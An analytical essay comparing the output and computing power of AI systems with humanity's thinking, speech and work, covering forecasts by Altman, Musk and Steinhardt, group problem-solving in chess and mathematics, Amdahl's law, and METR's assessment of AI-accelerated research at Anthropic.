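A fair version of the original headline would be: "In autumn 2025, on tasks that GPT-5 could do, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 7 million people, though the true number could be anywhere from 400,000 to 300 million."

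## Adding up the thinking of all humanity

The largest workforce we can compare with AI is all of humanity. Sam Altman predicts that one company's models will produce more tokens a day than everyone on Earth. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, predicts that AI will be smarter than all humans combined. To check either prediction, we need a total for humanity. We could add up the operations brains perform, the hours people spend thinking, the words they say and write, or the words they only think.

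### Four totals

If a brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is a very rough estimate, 8 billion brains together do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil argues that if the world's AIs did orders of magnitude more arithmetic per second than this, we would have a good case for saying AI thought faster than humanity in an important sense.

The 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025 could do about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations a second at their peak, or 0.5 per cent of humanity's total. If the stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, it would catch up in mid-2031. That date depends on the estimate for the brain. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the chips would catch up in autumn 2026 at the low end or in 2036 at the high end.

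We can measure human thinking in hours without a theory of the brain. A billion knowledge workers, each working 1,900 hours a year, put in 1.9 trillion hours. If all 8 billion people are awake for 16 hours a day, humanity has about 47 trillion waking hours a year, roughly 25 times as many. The measure's weakness is that it counts an hour of daydreaming as much as an hour of surgery.

For speech and writing, Thompson assumes 20,000 words a day for each of 8 billion people, which makes 160 trillion words, or about 213 trillion tokens. A second analysis by Thompson (2026) uses better evidence. A 2007 study estimated that people speak about 16,000 words a day, but a 2024 replication with 2,197 participants lowered this to about 13,000. Thompson adds 3,000 for typing and other writing to get 176 trillion tokens a day for 8.3 billion people. The two totals differ by less than a fifth, which won't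 matter much here.

People also think in words that they never say. Epoch AI assumes a rate of 380 words a minute, at which a person would think about 365,000 words in 16 waking hours. For 8 billion people, that is 3.9 quadrillion tokens a day (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), or 18 times as many as they say and write. At Korba's 4,000 words a minute, it would be 41 quadrillion.

### Google's share of each total

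Google is a convenient test of these totals because it publishes how many tokens its models process. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. The 2026 figure works out at about 107 trillion tokens a day.

| Total for humanity | Amount | Google's share |
|---|---|---|
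| Arithmetic | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s | 0.002% to 0.009% |
| Waking hours | 47 trillion a year | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| Knowledge workers' hours | 1.9 trillion a year | 0.5% to 5% |
| Inner speech | 3.9 quadrillion tokens a day | 2.7% |
| Speech and writing | 213 trillion tokens a day | 50% |

The share of arithmetic assumes that each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5. The two rows of hours assume that Google's models wrote a quarter of its tokens, and that a model writes 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, as in Epoch AI's example of a programming task.

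Using the same figure of 3.2 quadrillion tokens, someone could make Google's AI look enormous by saying that it already handles half as many words as humanity, or tiny by saying that it does less than a hundredth of a per cent of humanity's computing.

### Reading as well as writing

The 50 per cent figure is the easiest to repeat but the least fair, because Google counts every token its models process, including everything they read, while the human total covers only what people say and write.

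One fix is to count only what each side produces. Pichai doesn't say how many of Google's tokens its models wrote, so we have to guess. Thompson assumes the models read three tokens for each one they write, which gives 27 trillion written tokens a day, or 13 per cent of humanity's speech and writing. If they read eight for each one they write, the share is under 6 per cent.

Thompson's support for the ratio of three to one is weak. Thompson calls it typical of chat, but elsewhere cites estimates for chat that put reading at about 5 per cent of the total and writing at 95. Thompson also derives a ratio of 77 to 23 by subtracting a rough figure for the tokens OpenAI generates from the total that Google processes. Because the figures come from different companies, the result isn't a ratio for either of them.

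The other fix is to add what people read and hear to the human total. In Thompson's second estimate, people speak 13,000 words a day and write 3,000. If every spoken word has one listener, people also hear 13,000 words each on average. If they read for an hour a day at 238 words a minute, that adds about 14,000. The total is about 43,000 words per person per day, or 480 trillion tokens for humanity, and Google's share is 22 per cent. That share would be lower still if we included television and lectures, where one speaker has many listeners.

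A model may also read the same text many times. Suppose a user and a chatbot take ten turns each and write 100 words per turn. If the app sends the whole conversation to the model before every reply, the model reads 10,000 words in total, though the conversation is only 2,000 words long. The user remembers the earlier turns and reads only the chatbot's 1,000 words. Counting each rereading as new thought would credit the model with more thinking just because its memory is worse.

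Pichai calls tokens "the fundamental units of data our models process", and that data can include text, pictures and video. If the AI total includes pictures and video, the human total should include what people see, but there is no agreed way to convert eyesight into tokens.

### What counts as thinking

Any of these totals can change greatly depending on which mental activity counts. The same rule should apply to the machines.

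The arithmetic total includes sleeping brains, whereas the inner speech total excludes eight hours of sleep a night. Leaving out sleep would reduce the arithmetic total by a third. But sleep seems to help people retain what they learned during the day, so it makes sense to include it when the AI's total includes training, and to leave it out when the AI's total covers only answering users.

Perception and movement are harder to separate from the rest. If only a tenth of the brain's computing goes into anything we would call thinking, humanity's total falls to 8 × 10²³ FLOP/s, and the world's chips would catch up in early 2029 instead of mid-2031. But many of those chips generate video or choose what people see on social media, and it would be inconsistent to exclude human eyesight while still counting the chips that generate video.

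A lot of inner speech repeats things such as shopping lists, old arguments and the chorus of a song. If 90 per cent of it is repetition, the remaining 10 per cent comes to about 390 trillion tokens a day, and Google's share rises from under 3 per cent to 27 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is only an illustration, since it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real one. Machine output is repetitive too, because chatbots write similar answers when many people ask the same question.

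Some thought has no words. A carpenter who pictures how two pieces of wood will fit together produces no tokens. If people talk to themselves for only a quarter of their waking hours, the total for inner speech falls to about 1 quadrillion tokens a day and Google's share rises to 11 per cent. People think just as much in this example, but the count leaves out whatever they did in the other three quarters. Hours are a better measure than words here because they include time spent picturing things.

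Counting only thought about the problem at hand makes the biggest difference. UNESCO estimated that the world had the equivalent of about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018. At 2,000 hours a year each, they work about 18 billion hours, or one hour for every 2,600 that humanity spends awake. If they thought in words at Epoch AI's rate throughout an eight-hour day, their thinking that day would come to 2.1 trillion tokens, and Google's models process 50 times as many in a day.

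So Google handles under 3 per cent as many tokens as humanity thinks, or 50 times as many as the world's researchers think at work. The second comparison is misleading because it counts only research thinking for humans but all tokens for Google, most of which presumably went to search summaries, emails and other uses unrelated to research. A comparison for a particular problem should count only the human thinking and AI tokens devoted to that problem. If 50 mathematicians are working on a conjecture, for example, the human total is the 100,000 hours a year they spend on it between them, not humanity's 47 trillion.

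### Calendar years and working years

People sometimes express an AI's work in years instead of tokens, but a year can mean a working year or a calendar year. A person who works eight hours a day, five days a week and 50 weeks a year works 2,000 hours. A calendar year has 8,760 hours, so a machine that never stops runs for about 4.4 working years in each calendar year.

This matters for the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's forecast about GPT2030, a hypothetical language model of 2030. He predicted that the computing power used to train it would be enough for it to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed. Each copy would work five times as fast as a person, so 1.8 million copies could finish the work in 2.4 months.

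*How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to make that figure easier to picture. GPT2030 would do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, or about 25,000 years a day. These are calendar years, because the copies run day and night. The post calculates that it would take around 40 million people working ordinary hours to keep up, which is more than the world's 30 million or so software engineers and close to the labour force of Germany.

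| Meaning of "a year of work" | Hours | People needed to do 1.8 million years in 2.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year without breaks | 8,760 | 39 million |
| A person's working year | 2,000 | 9 million |

Someone who read the forecast without the post could easily assume it meant working years, since people usually talk about jobs that way. They would conclude that GPT2030 does less than a third of the work of the world's software engineers, although under Steinhardt's assumptions it does about 30 per cent more work than all of them combined.

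The post also uses a second figure from Steinhardt, 2,500 years of learning in a day. This is a tenth of the 25,000-year figure because it assumes only a million copies and leaves out their speed. By the post's estimates, it would still be about a third of the studying done by all the world's PhD students, and over ten times the work of all AI researchers. The post says it would be "thousands of times" the work of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but its own numbers for the three companies give about 940 times.

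The estimate of the number of PhD students is also uncertain. The post starts with 222 million people in tertiary education and assumes that the share of them doing PhDs is the same as the share of graduates who have one. That could be quite wrong, since a PhD takes longer than most degrees and many PhD students never finish.

A reader commenting on the post calculates that 9 billion people working eight hours a day would do about 8.2 million calendar years of work each day. GPT2030's 25,000 years a day is 0.3 per cent of that. The post also states that GPT2030 would not do more work than humanity, even though 1.8 million years sounds like a lot.

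Another reader objects to equating a year of machine learning with a year of human learning. By the age of 30, a person's brain has performed about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-4, and people learn languages and mathematics from far fewer examples. A copy that studies for a year may therefore learn much less than a student would. The reader accepts the comparison for producing knowledge that others can use, such as scientific papers, but this doesn't establish whether a million copies would produce a million times as many useful papers.

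### Altman's prediction about tokens

In December 2025, Altman predicted that a company's models would be "outputting more tokens per day than all of humanity put together", and later 10 times and then 100 times as many. He put an AI company's output at the time at roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, which was about 5 per cent of what people say and write.

Generating 10 trillion tokens a day is plausible for OpenAI. a16z's *State of AI* puts OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies use its models, at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If that includes the text the models read, and they read three tokens for each one they generate, then the API generated a little over 2 trillion. ChatGPT would have had to generate the other 8 trillion or so. That is about 2,000 tokens for each of its 4 billion daily messages, half of what Epoch AI assumed.

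The prediction can be tested if "output" means the tokens that models write and "humanity" means what people say and write. A company would then need to generate between 176 and 213 trillion tokens a day, which Thompson expects to happen by January 2027. The calculation starts with the estimated 15.75 trillion tokens a day that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, generated at the end of 2025, and assumes tenfold growth each year.

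Tenfold growth a year may be too high an estimate. Google's total grew about 50-fold in the year to May 2025, but only about sevenfold in the year after that. If Google generates 27 trillion tokens a day and keeps growing sevenfold a year, it will pass humanity around the middle of 2027. If it reads eight tokens for each one it writes, it will pass humanity in autumn 2027.

Thompson also projected that all AI models combined would overtake humanity by June 2026, but the figures listed since then do not confirm it. China's models reached 140 trillion tokens a day in March, and Google's reached 107 trillion in May. By Thompson's ratio, only about 62 trillion of those 247 trillion tokens would be output. For AI to overtake humanity, the other American companies would have had to generate well over 100 trillion a day, which is possible but much more than one would expect from Altman's figure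 six months earlier.

If inner speech counts, the target rises to 3.9 quadrillion tokens a day. A company that started at 10 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and grew tenfold a year would reach that in mid-2028. Altman's version, with 100 times humanity's output, would also exceed inner speech, unless people think at Korba's 4,000 words a minute.

The prediction could come true without AI doing any more useful work. Thompson notes that reasoning models use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per question as models that answer directly. If a company that generates 10 trillion tokens a day switched all its users to a model that writes 20 times as much per answer, it would generate 200 trillion tokens a day without answering any more questions. If models instead learned to solve the same problems with a tenth of the tokens, the prediction could fail even though AI was doing more useful work.

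### Musk's prediction about intelligence

Musk has phrased his prediction in different ways. *Live from Davos 2026*, the World Economic Forum's live blog of its January 2026 meeting (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026), quotes him as saying that "AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030. PPC Land's *Musk predicts AI will surpass all humanity by 2030 in Davos talk* has a longer version of the sentence, in which he says "probably" and gives the date as 2030 or 2031. He also expected AI to be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. In a later interview, he said that AI may exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in around five years (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*).

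Nobody knows how to measure a sum of intelligence. Adding up 8 billion IQ scores wouldn't do it, because an IQ score only shows where someone ranks among other people. Two people who each score 100 don't add up to one who scores 200. To test the prediction, we have to replace "smarter" with something measurable, and different replacements give different answers.

| Meaning of "smarter than all humans" | True if | False if |
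|---|---|---|
| More computing | AI chips do more than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s | They do less |
| Better than each person | One AI beats the best person at every task on an agreed list | Somebody beats it at any task |
| Better than everyone's separate efforts | AI solves more of an agreed set of problems than all people do between them | People solve more |
| Better than people working together | AI makes more progress than the world's institutions on the same open problems in the same time | The institutions make more |

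The first row fits Musk's dates surprisingly well, since the extrapolation from chip sales also gave mid-2031. This supports his dates only weakly, because it depends on the rough estimate for the brain and on software that nobody has written.

The second and third rows can give different results. Suppose ten specialists take a test of 100 questions, ten from each of their fields, and each can answer only the ten in their own field. An AI that answers six questions correctly in every field scores 60, six times as much as any specialist. But each specialist still beats it in their own field, and together they answer all 100. If "smarter than any individual" means having the highest total score, this AI already qualifies. To be smarter than humanity collectively, it would have to answer at least the other 40 questions too.

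Musk's interview suggests an even stricter test. He expects that AI will be able to do everything better than people, "apart from being human, perhaps". A single ordinary task that people still do better would refute that, even if AI were far ahead on everything else. The agreed list of tasks would also matter a lot, because a list of exam questions leaves out practical work such as plumbing.

Whoever sets up the comparison must also decide whether "AI" means one system or every system in the world, and whether humanity may use AI during the contest. If people can use the same AI, they can copy its answers, so humanity can't do worse than a draw.

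## What groups of people and copies of an AI achieve together

The total hours people spend thinking predict what humanity can achieve when every extra hour adds the same amount. This is true of some work, such as marking exam papers, where two thousand people get through about twice as many as one thousand. For other work, a group's results depend more on how it divides the job and combines the answers than on how many members it has. The same applies to the millions of AI workers estimated from the number of chips.

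### One player against 50,000

In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a World Team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The crowd probably spent more total hours thinking than Kasparov did. He had 12 hours for each move. If all 50,000 people had spent one minute each on a move, their total would have been 833 hours, about 70 times his limit.

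The team did much better than the internet voters whom Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, easily beat in 1996. For the 1999 game, the organisers recruited four strong young players to recommend moves, and set up a forum where the team could discuss them. One of the four, Irina Krush, kept a record of suggested lines of play and the replies that refuted them. The team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes against the advice of the other three. On move 26, her choice won by 42.61 per cent of the vote to 42.14.

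Later computer analysis proved that the position after move 50 was a draw if both sides played correctly. On move 54, the voters again chose Krush's recommendation, but this time it was a losing mistake. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have kept the draw.

The game is weaker evidence than it first appears of what one brilliant player or a large crowd can do. Kasparov sometimes consulted two other strong players, and he read the team's public forum during the game. A small number of strong players and dedicated amateurs did most of the team's analysis, with help from chess programs.

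### Forty mathematicians on a blog

In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked readers of his blog to help him find a proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem that used more elementary methods than the existing one. The theorem is about something like noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. If you mark a fixed share of the squares, however small, and the board has enough dimensions, you must complete a line. More than 40 people contributed to what became the Polymath Project, and after seven weeks Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved.

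A bad idea did little harm to the mathematicians' work, because others could check it and move on, while a good idea remained available for everyone to build on. The chess team had to commit to one move at a time, and a single bad move could lose the game.

Suppose each mathematician has a 2 per cent chance of finding the step that a proof needs, independently of the others. With 40 mathematicians, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one finds it, and 400 would almost certainly succeed. If a chess team avoids a losing mistake on 99 per cent of its moves, however, it gets through 50 moves safely only about 60 per cent of the time. Adding voters helps the team only if they make each decision more accurate.

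Having many participants didn't guarantee success in mathematics either. A later Polymath project failed to solve the Erdős discrepancy problem. Terence Tao, one of the participants, solved it in 2015 by combining some of the project's arguments with recent advances in number theory.

Research on the gaps between prime numbers benefited from both individual and group work. In 2013, Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. A Polymath group refined his techniques and reduced the figure to 4,680, then used a method from James Maynard to reduce it to 246. Individuals found the new methods, and the group was very good at improving the results. Counting only the hours everyone spent on the problem would miss this difference.

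### Work that nobody can share out

Amdahl's law, which limits how much a fast mind gains when it has to wait for experiments, also limits a group:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (unshared part + shared part ÷ number of workers)**

If 90 per cent of a job can be shared out, 1,000 workers finish it 9.9 times as fast as one worker (1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,000)). One person working ten times as fast would finish slightly sooner, because they would also speed up the part that can't be shared.

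| Part of the job that workers can share | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times sooner | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The formula assumes working together takes no extra time. Suppose a job has 10 days of work that can't be divided among people and 90 days that can, and each member of the team adds 0.1 days of meetings and messages to the schedule. One worker takes about 100 days. A team of 30 takes 16 days, the shortest time for any team size. A team of 1,000 takes 110 days, longer than one person working alone.

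The law also assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. Suppose one worker spends 10 hours planning a review and 90 hours checking 900 documents. A thousand workers could finish the same review in just over 10 hours. If they instead spent the full 100 hours, they could check 900,000 documents. Someone comparing a person with a thousand agents therefore needs to know whether the agents' owner wants one answer sooner or many more answers, and whether there are 900,000 documents worth checking.

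### Copies that make the same mistakes

When many people estimate the same quantity, their separate errors partly cancel, so the average is usually more accurate than a typical estimate. Errors that they share don't cancel. *Correlation* measures how much two people's errors go together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If n estimates are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation, they carry as much information as this many independent estimates:

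**independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)**

With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand estimates are worth 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about 5. A million would also be worth about 5.

| Correlation between errors | Value of 10 estimates | Value of 1,000 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If each estimate is typically 10 per cent off, the average of 1,000 independent estimates is typically 0.3 per cent off. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is typically 4.5 per cent off. Ten people whose errors are almost unrelated could therefore do better than a thousand copies of one model.

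Copies of a model have the same weights and learned from the same text, so their errors may be highly correlated. The correlation varies by task, but a tester can measure it using questions with known answers. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. Two copies with independent errors would both be wrong on 4 per cent. If they are both wrong on 16 per cent, the correlation is (0.16 − 0.04) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.75, and even an unlimited number of copies is equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones.

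The formula is for averaging estimates. If the copies are instead searching for a solution that a program can check, the benefit of using more copies depends on whether they all fail on the same problems. Suppose two models each solve 30 per cent of problems on a single attempt. The first has a 30 per cent chance on every problem, so at least one of ten copies solves a given problem 97 per cent of the time. The second always solves the same 30 per cent of problems and never solves the others, so ten copies still solve 30 per cent.

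People's errors are correlated too, especially if they read each other's answers before giving their own. After move 10 of the Kasparov game, the organisers asked the four advisers to stop coordinating their recommendations, perhaps to get more variety. Someone running many copies of an AI could similarly give each copy different documents or instructions, or use models from several companies. That should help, though models from different companies may have learned the same mistakes from the same websites.

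### When research gets harder

In research, even people who divide the work well and make unrelated mistakes may find that doubling their number doesn't double their discoveries. The economist Charles Jones uses a formula like this in his models of economic growth:

**new ideas per year = constant × researchers^λ × existing ideas^φ**

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much additional researchers contribute at any one time. It is below 1 if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) determines how past discoveries affect new ones. It is above zero if earlier ideas make later ones easier to find, and below zero if earlier ideas make later ones harder to find.

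| λ | Effect of 1,000 times as many researchers on new ideas per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times as many |
| 0.75 | 178 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times |
| 0.25 | 5.6 times |

Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it takes more and more research to keep progress going at a steady rate. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took over 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

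The 18-fold increase in chip researchers probably kept progress from slowing. The data don't cleanly separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas becoming harder to find, and some of the research may have led to improvements that the measure of progress left out.

These results matter for any forecast that assumes each AI researcher will make a fixed number of discoveries. If research productivity halves every 13 years, a thousandfold increase in research effort would make up for about 130 years of decline at that rate. But a larger research force would also use up the easier ideas faster, so the benefit wouldn't last that long.

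### Thirty thousand agents at one company

According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

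That month, Anthropic also said it didn't believe its models had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor.) Anthropic let METR spend 11 weeks checking that claim, and in November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion.

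METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

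The finding of a lasting acceleration depends partly on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support the case for a single jump instead, but that case fails once the newer unreleased models are included. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold.

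Caution is still warranted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

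Even if progress has doubled, that is far less than the number of agents or the staff's own estimates might suggest. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

Amdahl's law could explain the gap even if nobody exaggerated. If AI made people 12 times as fast at some of the work and didn't affect the rest, the company would progress 1.9 times as fast if the unaffected part took up 48 per cent of the original time. That part might include training runs and decisions that only a few people can make. But if the real gain were 3 times instead of 12, the unaffected part would need to take up only 29 per cent. We can't tell which is right from the company-wide figure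 alone.

Before METR's report, people disagreed about how much faster the staff would have to work to double progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about 5 times, and puts the AI Futures Project model's figure at around 8 times. Anthropic had estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times the one it then observed, which the Redwood paper takes to mean about 40 times. If the staff's 12-fold estimate is roughly right, or too high, Anthropic's figure was much too high.

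Software development outside the AI companies shows a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Amdahl's law would give that result if writing code had originally taken about 36 per cent of the time needed for a release. Programmers might also have used some of the extra code for experiments or larger releases, so the other 64 per cent need not all have been a bottleneck.

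### The limits of human attention

Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. To give an idea of the scale, Raj reports that in safety monitoring, an automatic system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further review, and about 50 reach a person.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which AI does most of the work and people still choose its direction. The Decoder reports that in this scenario, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If it did the work of 100,000, each person would oversee as much work as 1,000 people do now, and in a 40-hour week could spend 2.4 minutes on what each of those 1,000 would have produced. If it did the work of 10,000, they would have 24 minutes. Either might be enough for routine work that programs can check, but a few minutes isn't long to understand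 a week of original research.

Some delays would remain even without human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* repeats the company's examples of delays that more intelligence can't shorten, such as the decades of use needed to learn a drug's long-term effects and the wait until a constitution allows an election.

### What copies can do that people can't

Most of what we know about large groups comes from groups of people, and copies of an AI avoid some of the problems these groups have. A new employee may need months of training before being useful. A company that has trained one model can start another thousand copies as soon as it has the chips, and each begins with everything the first one learned in training. The company can also shut them down when the job ends.

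Copies of an AI can share some information more directly than people can. A thousand people who need to know what is in a long report each have to read it or rely on somebody's summary, but one copy of an AI can process the report and save the intermediate results in a KV cache, which the other copies can often load instead of reading the report again.

Close coordination could also make larger teams worthwhile. In the earlier example, each worker added 0.1 days of meetings and messages. If each copy added only 0.001 days, the best team would have 300 members instead of 30 and would finish in 10.6 days instead of 16. Nearly all of that time is the 10 days of work that can't be divided. A group of people can't shorten those 10 days much, but the owner of an AI could by running it on faster hardware.

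Mistakes spread between copies as quickly as correct findings do. If one copy writes a false conclusion in the shared notes, a thousand others may build on it, which makes them more likely to make the same errors. It might be better to let copies work separately at first and then compare their results. Current models also don't automatically learn from each other's work. Unless their company trains them again, they depend on notes and other text to pass on what they find.

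Running a job with 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of an AI is an inexpensive way to find out how much the job gains from extra copies. If the results stop improving at 100, a million copies may not do any better.

### Whether one person is the right opponent

Some researchers think that comparing AI with even one person misunderstands human intelligence. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (February 2026), Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, two professors at the University of Western Australia, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. Scientists depend on shared methods, institutions and a language that people developed over thousands of years. Groups can also do better than their most capable members if their members have different perspectives, communicate and coordinate. In their view, it is a category error to compare AI with people as if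 they were competing on the same terms.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that it is more useful to compare a large model with writing, print, markets or bureaucracies than with an intelligent individual. Each of these helps people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, but people don't compare its intelligence with a person's.

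A language model that beats a doctor in an exam has learned from the writing of many thousands of doctors, researchers and patients, so in a sense the doctor is competing against the compressed knowledge of a large part of medicine. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger add that this group is narrower than it looks, because around 80 per cent of online content is in ten languages, while people speak more than 7,000. An AI that outperforms people on questions about English contracts might know very little about how a village in Papua New Guinea settles a land dispute.

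Doctors, like AIs, learn from other people's writing. We can say that one doctor diagnoses more accurately than another, even though both depend on textbooks and colleagues. A patient can likewise reasonably ask whether a doctor's or an AI's diagnosis is more likely to be right, as long as we don't treat the answer as a measure of everything each has learned or could do.

Some of the essay's other claims look weaker than its main argument. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say that AI systems process information in isolation and remain derivative, but Anthropic's agents now do a large share of the work of a research organisation, and Rodriguez reports that AI recently helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. The essay also suggests that a shortage of human text will limit larger models, whereas METR saw no evidence of a major data bottleneck over the next 12 months,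 though it isn't confident about this. This evidence doesn't show that AI forms social bonds or understands shared values, which matter more to the two professors than test scores do.

The comparison with a market or a library also becomes less natural as AI does more by itself. A library doesn't debug a program or decide which experiment to run next. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a bureaucracy makes decisions without being a person. Perhaps a company's 30,000 agents are more like a department than one very clever employee, so it makes sense to compare them with a department of people.

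Individuals and institutions are both reasonable things to compare with AI, for different purposes:

| Purpose | Compare | Sign that the comparison has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who does one task | A person with the usual tools, and one AI system | A win on the task becomes a claim about replacing the whole profession |
| Deciding how to organise a team | People alone, AI alone, and people with AI | Nobody tested the combination that the firm will use |
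| Forecasting the pace of research | A laboratory with its equipment and staff, before and after it adopts AI | The forecast multiplies the number of agents by one scientist's output |
| Judging whether AI could outdo human institutions | Organisations on the same open problems, with the same time and access to experiments | The AI gets credit for what people discovered and wrote down before the contest began |
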